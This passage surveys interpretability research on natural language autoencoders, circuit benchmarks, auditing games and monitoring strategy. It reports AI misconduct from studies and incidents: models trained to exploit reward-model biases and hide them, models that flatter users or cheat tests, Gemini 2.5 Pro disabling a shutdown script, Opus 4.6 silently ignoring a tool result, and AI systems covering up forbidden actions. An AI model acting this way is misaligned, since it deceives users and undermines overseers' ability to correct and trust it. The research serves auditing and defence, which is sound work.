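The invented quotations in the rabbit description are typical. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) studied descriptions from four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. They split the descriptions into separate claims and had a language model check each one against the source text. They also tested how well a judge could answer questions about the text from the description alone, and whether the judge could pick the true continuation from ten options.

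| Target model | Questions answered correctly | Continuation identified | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Share of the description they take up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 98.0% | 92.6% | 74.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7% | 96.6% | 83.1% | 67.5% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7% | 98.2% | 76.3% | 55.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% | 99.0% | 76.4% | 56.9% |

The descriptions are therefore informative as a whole, although the text doesn't support most of their individual claims. In one example, the text gave the rapper Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description gave three other names. The check may be too strict on some claims, though not on wrong names like these, because a guess about what comes next can reflect the activation even when the text doesn't support it.

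A false sentence can still help with reconstruction. Suppose the verbaliser writes "the text mentions King Sejong" for every passage about the Korean court, whether or not Sejong appears in it. The reconstructor can learn to turn this sentence into the right kind of activation, so both models get a low loss. Šekrst and Geld point out that a sentence can identify an activation without describing it correctly, and the loss rewards only identification.

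Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found something similar in Opus 4.6, where descriptions of a passage about Korean historical records named a specific source that the passage did not mention. Claims about a text's theme were generally true more often than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more reliable than those that appeared once. Deleting a true claim from a description raised the reconstruction error more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to identify individual false claims. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) warns that in such tests, an edit that affects more than the intended claim can make the claim seem several times as important as it is.

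If true claims help reconstruction more than false ones do, training should gradually remove the false ones. In Anthropic's NLAs, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. When Lek and colleagues trained NLAs for three open models, unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved, and the writing got worse.

Flow-NLA is a proposed variant that changes what the loss rewards. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. A description that establishes only that it is horizontal rules out half the possibilities, but left and right cancel out, so the reconstructor's best single guess does not improve and the original loss gives the description no reward. Flow-NLA instead gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation to clean up. If the noisy copy could have come from either right or up, "horizontal" shows that it came from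 right, and the description is rewarded. Flow-NLA kept most of the gains in usefulness and limited the growth in confabulation, but it still does not check claims against the text.

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) used a judge model for the last 50 rounds of training to reward true claims about the text and penalise false ones. This made the descriptions considerably more accurate. When they used the judge throughout training, the verbaliser learned to write vague, hedged statements. Such a judge can check only claims about the text, so it cannot correct a false claim about what the model is planning.

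### Hidden codes and paraphrases

The verbaliser and reconstructor could also develop a private code, in which the wording or order of a description carries information that people cannot see. In early experiments without the warm start, the text sometimes turned into gibberish while the FVE rose.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for subtler codes by rewording the descriptions, shuffling their passages and translating them into French, then measuring the FVE again. It fell only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. Condensing a description to two or three sentences lowered the FVE much more, but condensing also removes real information. Lanham and colleagues had earlier used the same kind of test to look for codes in written reasoning.

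The test rules out codes that depend on exact wording, but it would not detect every misleading convention. If the verbaliser uses false details as labels for broad themes, those details survive rewording. For example, a mention of King Sejong remains after a paraphrase or a translation into French.

### What a description can add or leave out

Because the verbaliser is a full language model, it may draw conclusions that the target never drew. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B either a document or NLA descriptions of four to eight activations from that document, then asked about a blogger's age, a book's historical period or an essay writer's native language. Qwen answered more accurately from the descriptions than from the document with almost all of 32 phrasings of the questions.

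This is further evidence that descriptions do more than repeat the text. The activations may contain an inference about the writer that Qwen does not normally output. Or they may contain only details of style, from which the verbaliser infers, for example, that a passage is from the 18th century. Accuracy would be the same in both cases, but the description would faithfully report an inference made by Qwen only in the first.

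Descriptions can also omit information that the target uses. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the possibility that some of this information can't be put into words. For example, a model with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off, may be unable to name the trigger even though other methods can find it in the activations. The training objective also causes omissions, because a detail that matters to an auditor may contribute little to reconstruction. In Bazzani and Mossing's tests, after early training, descriptions became worse at revealing a book's period and the techniques behind answers to mathematics problems, while reconstruction kept improving.

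NLAs need a lot of computation, which limits how much of a conversation researchers can examine. Training the NLA for Gemma-3-27B took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors after the warm start. A trained NLA writes about 500 tokens for every activation, so describing the activation at every token becomes impractical beyond roughly 10,000 tokens. Bazzani and Mossing tried averaging the activations over a stretch of text and describing the average. This helped reveal that a model had invented facts, which leaves traces across a whole passage, but made it harder to find a secret word whose traces were concentrated at one point.

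An open-ended description does have an advantage over an oracle's answer, because no question can influence it. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, simply rewording a question changed the scores by up to ten percentage points. The unprompted descriptions have also led researchers to causes they had not thought to ask about. When early versions of Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, the descriptions referred to a Russian-speaking user well before the reply began. The researchers then found faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language. They have since used NLAs to audit a model with a hidden objective and to investigate why Opus 4.6 ignored a rigged calculator.

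Even a perfectly accurate description covers only one activation at one layer. It does not show which parts of the activation led to each sentence, how earlier layers produced those parts or what later layers do with them. According to Bazzani and Mossing, the study of prompt edits by Karvonen, Ong and colleagues found that NLAs were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether an edit would change a model's behaviour. In the couplet, the description shows that "rabbit" is present at the line break, but not how the model found a rhyme for "grab it" or composed a line ending in "rabbit".

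## Using each approach to check the other

Researchers cannot look up what a language model believes or which algorithm it follows. So they test both kinds of explanation on models where they planted the answer, either by building a known algorithm into the weights or by training the model to behave oddly for a known reason. If a method cannot recover a planted answer, there is little reason to trust it where nobody knows the answer.

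### Networks compiled from known programs

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) built *Tracr*, a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose instructions correspond to parts of a transformer. An instruction that changes each token separately becomes a multilayer perceptron (MLP), and one that selects positions and averages a value over them becomes an attention head.

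One of their programs computes, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". For the input x, a, c, x, it has two steps:

1. The MLP writes 1 for each "x" and 0 for anything else, which gives 1, 0, 0, 1.
2. The attention head averages these numbers over the current and earlier positions, which gives 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

The compiled network's residual stream has 14 numbers per token. Twelve hold the input, and each of the other two is reserved for one step. Researchers can therefore compare any proposed explanation with the program, part by part.

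These compiled networks are unlike trained ones, because most of their weights and activations are zero and no features overlap. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) made more realistic versions by training ordinary transformers to follow the compiled circuits. They patched matching parts of each transformer and its compiled counterpart, and penalised the transformer when the outputs differed.

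This is not enough, because parts outside the circuit can still affect the output. Suppose the circuit should compute 3x + 2, and the network adds up three parts that give 3x + 2, x and −x. The network's answers are always right, and patching the first part has the predicted effect. But when x is 1, patching in the second part's value from a run where x is 4 changes the output from 5 to 5 + 4 − 1 = 8. Gupta and colleagues therefore added a penalty for any change in the output when they patched a part outside the circuit.

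The result was 86 networks with known circuits. Gupta and colleagues used 16 of them to compare five automatic methods of finding circuits. ACDC, which removes all but the connections that matter, clearly beat a method that selects whole components. Edge attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each connection, did poorly, but a version that takes the gradient at several points between the two inputs was competitive with ACDC.

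Such networks are hard to produce. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) applied the same training to 30 more programs, and 21 of the resulting transformers failed to reproduce their program's behaviour on new inputs. One more program did not compile in time, which left eight usable networks. The benchmark may therefore favour algorithms that transformers learn easily.

Researchers who find a circuit must also work out what its parts do. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) gave language models 84 of the known circuits and had them explain the components. For each component, the model examined activations, proposed a role and tested it by ablation or patching. If the test refuted the proposal, the model could revise it up to twice.

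The best of four models correctly classified 79% of the components into five kinds of role, compared with 44% for always choosing the most common kind. The best result for describing the whole task was 83%. Descriptions of individual components were weaker, scoring at most 0.59 out of 1. The models' proposals usually fitted what they had observed, and most failures came when the models tried to test those proposals. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but only 52% of its code ran without an error.

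Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, a general coding agent, without prescribing a procedure. It ran a causal test on only 15 of them, and in four cases it inferred the task from the examples without loading the network. Yet it described the tasks correctly as often as the same model did when following the full procedure. A correct description can therefore be a good guess from inputs and outputs, so benchmarks also need to check explanations of what the network's parts do.

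### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, compared methods mainly on ordinary language models. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark includes the indirect-object task, arithmetic and two sets of multiple-choice questions. Since nobody knows the true circuits in these models, its scores measure how closely a circuit C reproduces the behaviour of the full model N:

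f(C) = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(N) − m(∅)]

Here m is the difference between the scores of two answers, one correct for the original prompt and the other correct for an altered prompt, and ∅ is the model with everything ablated. A perfect match gives f = 1. Mueller and colleagues used each method to find circuits of many sizes and averaged the gap |1 − f| over those sizes, so that a method's result would not depend on one favorable size.

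They also trained one transformer to follow a known indirect-object circuit. For that network, the score is the chance that a method ranks a random true connection above a random false one. The table gives some of the results.

| Method | Gap, GPT-2 small, indirect objects | Gap, Llama 3.1 8B, easy science questions | Known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient estimate, several input steps | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.71 |
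| Gradient estimate, several activation steps | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.81 |
| Patching every connection | 0.02 | not run | 0.28 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Gradient estimate for whole components | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.30 |
| Random | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.44 |

The method in the first row did best overall. Methods that score whole components did badly, probably because keeping a component means keeping all its connections. Information flow routes, which compare what one part writes with what another reads but don't test causal effects, were also weak on the language models.

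The results in the last column don't match the others well. Patching every connection gave the smallest gap on GPT-2 small but did worse than chance on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that its results were uneven because they ran this slow method on fewer examples and because testing connections one at a time can miss their joint effects. One known circuit is not enough to be sure, but this result suggests that a method can match a model's behaviour closely and still be poor at identifying true connections elsewhere.

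The benchmark's other half tests methods for finding a variable inside an activation. For example, a model that adds 17 and 25 by the school method carries a 1. If researchers replace that 1 with the 0 carried in 30 + 47, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. Distributed alignment search, which learns the relevant directions from such predictions, performed best across the tasks. Features from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did no better than the individual numbers in the activation. Mueller and colleagues call these numbers neurons, but they are mostly entries of the residual stream, not the MLP neurons that Cammarata reads.

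No method found the carry convincingly. Distributed alignment search averaged 54% on Llama 3.1 8B, and the results for Google's Gemma 2 2B were at chance. The methods may be too weak, or the models may not carry at all, as an attribution graph suggested for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The benchmark can't show which explanation is right, because these models have no planted answer to check against.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that later entries improved the scores. For circuits, averaging the scores of several methods helped, as did discarding connections whose effect changed sign between samples. For variables, some of the gains came from non-linear maps. Those gains are harder to interpret, because Sutter and colleagues proved that a sufficiently flexible map can match a network to an algorithm the network does not use.

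### A model with a hidden objective

The compiled circuits are far smaller than anything in a production model. To test explanations on a commercial model, Anthropic researchers trained a motive, rather than an algorithm, into a variant of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The training text included invented documents about a research paper, supposedly from the University of Oxford. The paper listed 52 biases of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. For example, according to the documents, reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor.

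The researchers then trained the variant to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal this. To win, an auditor has to discover that the model has learned about the supposed biases and is exploiting them, not just notice a symptom such as the chocolate.

In 2025, three out of four human teams that played this game found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). People can play only once, because afterwards they know the answer, so Anthropic built AI agents that could play repeatedly. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025) reported that a single agent won 13% of the time. Agents tended to fixate on their first ideas, and combining the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data were both key to winning.

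The interpretability tools may have worked partly because they also led the agents back to the training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that the 2025 agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the same data as the altered model, but failed with one whose training data left out the invented documents. Labelling a feature involves looking up the passages that activate it, so the SAE may have been an indirect way to search for those documents. An auditor of a real model might have no such documents to find.

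In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the game with a natural language autoencoder (NLA) and a new SAE. They trained both on general text without the invented documents. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditing agent because it did not know about the original game.

Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, agents with an NLA won 12–15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for agents without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe and applied the NLA across the reply. Some of the NLA's output described the behaviour as an instance of known reward-model biases. The SAE had features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea that connected them, and it didn't reliably help agents, whether or not they had the training data.

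The 2026 figures can't be compared with the 13% from 2025 because the agent, its tools and the grading had all changed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues thought the old grader gave too little credit to reports that established the cause from the model's internals instead of its training data, so they added a clause to credit that evidence. Two of them also graded 22 reports by hand and adjusted the rubric until the grader agreed with them. The comparison between agents with and without NLAs is fairer because the same grader was used for all of them, although the new clause rewards the kind of evidence an NLA provides.

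The NLA was also not the best tool when training data was available. Agents that could search only the pretraining text often looked up "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost immediately. The NLA gave them no benefit and was almost a distraction. Agents that could also search the later training data did worse, because they assumed the problem had started there and mostly looked in the wrong place. The NLA did help these agents.

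It is also unclear how much of the answer came from the activations. The verbaliser started as a copy of the altered model, so it might detect signs of chocolate in an activation and add the Oxford paper from its own weights. One result counts against this explanation, which is that NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models, although they could presumably have drawn on the same knowledge. But this also means that success depended on choosing the right layer, and the researchers chose theirs because earlier work had already found a feature for reward-model bias there.

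Another method, *Diff Mining* (2026), found traces of this kind of objective without translating any activations. It looks for tokens whose output scores changed during fine-tuning. For a model trained with the 52 biases and then trained to hide them, the top tokens included "Kotlin" and "chocolate", which belong to individual biases, and "AI", which hints at their common theme.

### Many models, many planted behaviours

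A tool can do well on a single altered model by chance, so AuditBench contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Sheshadri and colleagues trained the models on either conversations that demonstrated the behaviour or documents that described it. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess. The tougher method also penalised confessions directly.

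An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses at the end. With ordinary conversation alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which did not use the model's internals, raised this to 58.0%. With this tool, a second model wrote many text openings, the model under investigation continued them outside the usual chat format, and the agent read the results.

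Tools that read or changed activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained with documents and the milder method against confession, but lowered it by about 3.5 percentage points on models with the tougher training. Activation oracles were among the strongest of these tools, while SAEs gave little benefit overall.

An SAE did make a large difference in one case, where the model was sceptical of AI regulation. The agent noticed this in only one of 16 runs by conversation alone, but in eight when SAE features related to AI governance guided its questions. It succeeded in 14 runs with an activation oracle and in 15 with the method of continuing text openings.

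A tool that reveals useful evidence by itself may still not help an agent. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three explanations for it:

- **Agents neglect tools.** When they had to write the text openings themselves, they never used the tool in two-thirds of runs.
- **Tools distract agents.** Pushing a model's activations towards honesty made it admit to faults it did not have, and the success rate fell to 22.3%.
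- **Agents miss the meaning of the evidence.** One model cheated on programming problems by writing in the answers to the tests. The SAE showed features for the input and output formats of such problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code.

These results come from one fairly small investigating model, and a more capable one might make better use of the same evidence. They are still a reason to check what an investigator concludes from an explanation, as well as whether the explanation contains the right information.

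### Why the model ignored a calculator

Researchers can also use NLAs and attribution graphs together to study a real model's behaviour. In pre-release tests of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic found that the model sometimes ignored surprising tool results. In one test, a user asked it to solve an arithmetic problem by running code. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy, despite instructions to report results accurately.

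The reply alone doesn't show whether the model overlooked the tool's result, rechecked the sum after seeing it, or worked out its answer beforehand and kept it. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied an NLA to the conversation, the descriptions suggested that the model had computed 491 before using the tool and later returned to that answer.

They then built an attribution graph. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model was reading the problem, before the tool had run. Another feature, for numbers ending in 92, was active at the tool's result. When the model wrote its final answer, it attended to both, but more strongly to its own earlier result. The graph supported the NLA's account and also compared the strength of the two influences, which the descriptions could not do.

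The NLA's descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. An auditor might take these mentions as evidence of a plan to mislead the user, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the model registered the discrepancy without having planned to deceive. The graph does not test this conclusion, which rests on the descriptions and is therefore less certain than the claim about the precomputed answer. Suppressing the features for 91 and checking whether the model then reported 492 would further test that claim.

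Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest working in this order more generally, using an NLA to form a hypothesis and then checking it with attribution graphs or other more resource-intensive methods.

### Planted causes and natural ones

In the rigged calculator case, the cause developed during ordinary training. In most of the other tests, researchers planted the cause deliberately, which may make it easier to find. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, readable part of a model's activations, whereas a fault that emerges over all of training may be more diffuse. Anthropic gives a similar warning about its own agents.

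AuditBench provides some evidence that the agent's success depends on how researchers plant the behaviours. Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, although both groups had the same 14 behaviours and differed only in how the researchers had trained them. Nobody knows which group a naturally misaligned model would resemble, or whether it would be harder than either.

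The audits also require less detail than the benchmarks with known circuits. To succeed, a report on the hidden objective must establish that the model knows about reward-model biases, but it need not explain how a request for an omelette activates that knowledge or how the knowledge leads the model to add chocolate. Even the graph in the calculator case, which identified two competing signals, did not show how Opus 4.6 had calculated 491.

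## Full mechanism or useful reading: what researchers disagree about

Researchers disagree about how much of a model's computation an explanation should recover. Some want to recover the whole algorithm of a large network. Others would settle for partial explanations that answer practical questions. For example, an auditor can identify a planted objective without knowing how the model computes anything. A few researchers doubt that large networks have any description short enough for a person to understand.

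### DeepMind's case for measurable tasks

In December 2025, Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced that it no longer aimed to fully reverse-engineer networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) recommends that researchers start from a problem that matters for the safety of artificial general intelligence, AI that could match people at most intellectual work. They should then choose a proxy task, an objective test on today's models that tracks progress on the problem, and try the simplest methods first.

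Their main example comes from Anthropic. In tests before release, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour, but it had also become much better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted from its activations a direction that represents being tested, its rate of misalignment rose to about 8%. Nanda explains in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, that the direction came from a simple comparison of prompts, so the researchers did not need to know how the model recognised a test. He says that ambitious reverse-engineering did not help here.

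Throughout the first half of 2024, the team tried to make sparse autoencoders (SAEs) reconstruct activations more accurately, which Nanda and his co-authors now consider a mistake. Perfect reconstruction would have been a great success, but they could not say what a slightly smaller error would allow anyone to do. They learned more from practical tests, in which SAEs were good at suggesting unexpected hypotheses, but simpler methods did better when researchers already knew which concept they were looking for.

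Sometimes the simplest way to explain a model's behaviour does not involve the network's internals. In one of the team's experiments, Gemini 2.5 Pro had to solve a series of mathematics problems and sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished. Its chain of thought suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. The researchers tested this explanation by stating in the prompt that shutdown came first, and the model then always complied.

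A proxy task can also mislead. Nanda and his co-authors imagine a lie detector that catches only open admissions, such as "I should lie now". The detector could get a perfect score on a benchmark and still miss a model that deceives people strategically.

One commenter on their post objected that the most important discoveries come from curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would be useful. The team accepts that undirected research may lead to the biggest breakthroughs and thinks some researchers should do it, though its members disagree about how many. But it expects too many people to choose such work anyway because it appeals to them. Its compromise is to explore freely for about two weeks, then check whether the results help with any objective task.

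*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that this kind of scoring will crowd out understanding. Studying internals takes more effort than reading outputs, yet both are judged on the same tasks, so researchers will keep the methods that score well, whether or not anyone learned how the model works. This is a risk, but a proxy task can also measure understanding. Nanda and his co-authors count auditing games as proxy tasks, along with any test of a falsifiable prediction about a model.

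The case for the pragmatic approach would be weaker if its methods repeatedly failed on new models, or if all the practical tests missed a dangerous behaviour that researchers found only by tracing a circuit.

### Anthropic's move towards monitoring

Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team used to focus on fully understanding networks by splitting them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. It now favours research that is likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It also studies model cognition at other levels of abstraction.

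Developers mostly monitor models by reading their outputs and written reasoning. Lindsey expects this to become less effective as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported a similar trend with GPT-6 Astra. AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. People investigating such incidents want to know what the model was "thinking" and what in its context influenced it. Anthropic would also like to predict how training will affect a model's alignment.

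The team's experience also supports this view. Lindsey reports that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has been difficult to produce, but that translating activations into text is proving tractable. Anthropic is starting to base production monitors on these translation tools, although he says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

A monitor can be useful without being reliable enough for that. Suppose one checks a million conversations, 100 of which contain sabotage, and flags 90% of those and 1% of the rest. It raises about 10,000 alarms, of which only 90 are real. Investigators can check the alarms with slower methods, so confabulated descriptions waste their time but do not necessarily mislead them. The ten missed cases are more serious, because nothing prompts anyone to look at them.

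Lindsey's team and DeepMind's still work differently. According to Nanda and his co-authors, Lindsey prefers to investigate a strange behaviour freely until he understands it, and uses objective tasks mainly as a final check.

Anthropic could test its new priorities by running the monitors on the model's activations from before each harmful act in past incidents. If the monitors usually missed plans that were absent from the written reasoning, they would add little to the methods they are meant to supplement.

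### What a partial reading cannot rule out

Supporters of the ambitious position want a full, bottom-up understanding of neural networks. Their best argument is that some safety claims require it. One good piece of evidence can show that a model has a hidden objective, but to show that it has none, researchers must account for everything that could influence its behaviour. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders leave 20–40% of the variance in activations unexplained, and that part could contain signs of a hidden objective. *What is the alignment macro-strategy into which pragmatic interpretability fits?* suggests that ambitious research might one day guarantee that an AI is reporting its beliefs honestly, and that pragmatic research has no comparable prospect.

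Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on networks with few connections, argues in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that a mechanistic account can separate hypotheses that predict the same behaviour, such as that a model is honest or that it is only pretending to be. He compares this to inspecting a running program with a debugger instead of printing a few values and guessing the rest. Gao also expects understanding to carry over to future models better than a technique that merely works. Someone who knows why a safety method works is more likely to predict when it will fail than a researcher who knows only that subtracting a direction changes a test result.

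Nanda thinks proving that a model contains no deception is too narrow a goal for the field. He expects that developers will catch a model doing something alarming, such as adding a security flaw to monitoring code, and will need to know whether it was scheming or confused. They could learn this from a partial account of how the model works. According to a summary of his interview with Robert Wiblin, he thinks the most ambitious version of the field is probably dead. His team is more cautious in its post, where it accepts that ambitious reverse-engineering might succeed with more time and investment and says the work need not stop.

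*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* argues that both sides are partly right and proposes training the explainer at scale. It accompanies work on predictive concept decoders, in which one network compresses activations into a short list of concepts and another uses only that list to answer questions about the model. Researchers can inspect the list, whereas an ordinary activation oracle gives them nothing to inspect between the activation and the answer. But a concept can carry more information than its label suggests, as research on concept bottlenecks has shown.

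### Cammarata's reasons for optimism

Gao explains why full understanding would be valuable but doesn't show that it is possible. Cammarata offers reasons to think it is. In his account, researchers began by studying neurons directly but gave this up because networks seemed to need untangling first. His audits suggest that most neurons are readable, and he reports similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters. If he is right, researchers can skip the untangling and avoid the errors it introduces. AI agents could then run very large numbers of experiments on neurons and their connections.

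Cammarata also thinks the original evidence for knots was weak. In 2019, he and Olah found a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, and this became the example that introduced superposition. He now says that no later neuron reads that combination of neurons, so the network was not using it to store the car feature. He knows of no other published circuit like it.

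Cammarata feels he mostly understands only one non-trivial network, an image classifier. Naming a language model's neurons still does not explain how hundreds of thousands of them combine to produce one word. Agents could write such an explanation, but it might be too long for anyone to read. Like other explanations written by language models, it could also be plausible without being faithful.

If the neurons are as readable as Cammarata believes, their labels should help researchers predict the effect of changing several neurons together in a new way. Full understanding would look less reachable if these predictions got much worse as more neurons were changed, or if larger models had a larger share of neurons without a clear role.

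Such tests need controls, because researchers can easily find patterns by chance in a large network. If each of Llama 3.1 8B's roughly 459,000 neurons had a 1 in 10,000 chance of fitting a description by accident, about 46 would fit it. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) recall a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard software found areas of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the analysis made many comparisons without correcting for chance. Méloux and colleagues recommend treating every explanation as a statistical estimate, stating its uncertainty and testing it against specific alternatives. The same standard would apply to the simpler readings that pragmatic researchers use.

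### OpenAI's arrangement with Goodfire

The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI 'Thinks'* reports that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, Cammarata's employer. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other OpenAI leaders spoke to Goodfire several times in 2026 while OpenAI's staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*, Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's research. Goodfire reportedly turned down the purchase because it thought it could be more valuable in other ways.

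OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names Goodfire as one of four outside assessors, alongside METR and two AI research groups, Apollo Research and Transluce. Goodfire will place researchers inside OpenAI to analyse the internals of its models, mainly to monitor and debug training runs and to improve alignment. The findings are primarily for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish some of them. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this looks much like contract work, but he welcomes the extra help with interpretability.

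The arrangement shows that OpenAI finds this kind of research useful, but it is weak evidence that full understanding is possible. DeepMind's pragmatic team recommends work like monitoring and debugging. If Goodfire traced a training fault to particular neurons after simpler methods had failed, that would support Cammarata's choice of units, even without a complete account of the model.

### Is there a short description to find?

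Dan Hendrycks, who directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott doubt that such an account is possible. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), they describe large networks as complex systems whose behaviour depends on so many interacting parts that a list of parts explains little. They doubt that anyone can compress a terabyte-sized model into an explanation a person could grasp. They would rather start with patterns spread across many neurons and study how those relate to behaviour.

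This objection could be strong, because almost every possible set of weights has no exact summary much shorter than itself. Weights are stored as a file of bits. There are 2ⁿ possible files of n bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻⁹⁹⁹ descriptions at least 1,000 bits shorter, so fewer than one file in 2⁹⁹⁹ can have such a description.

However, training does not pick weights at random, and an explanation needs to describe what the weights compute, not every number. For example, one line of trigonometry closely approximates the scores of the network that adds modulo 113. Language models are harder to describe because they also store facts. No formula gives "Paris" for France and "Canberra" for Australia, so a complete description would have to list the capitals. It could still be manageable as a long list of facts with a short account of how the model looks them up. Nobody knows whether abilities such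 as judging the tone of a letter can be divided up this way.

A long explanation may also be good enough. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher argued that a long causal account is still an explanation. If so, AI agents could search an account too long for any person to read. The people relying on it would then have to trust the search, particularly if they wanted to know that something was absent.

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Chris Potts responds to a different sceptical claim, that the field has not produced major innovations. He points out that an attribution method helped researchers find a state-of-the-art image classifier in 2013, and that the discovery of induction heads led to better state space models, an alternative to transformers. These examples show that interpretability can be useful, but they relied on partial explanations, so Hendrycks and Hiscott could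 accept them and still doubt that a complete explanation exists.

Their position would be hard to maintain if researchers could describe one capable language model in far less space than its weights take up, and use that description to predict its behaviour on new inputs and after new changes to its activations. Failed attempts are weaker evidence, because no general procedure can find the shortest description of a file. The trend as models grow may be more informative. In the Gemma 3 family, the number of neurons needed to account for one token grows more slowly than model size.
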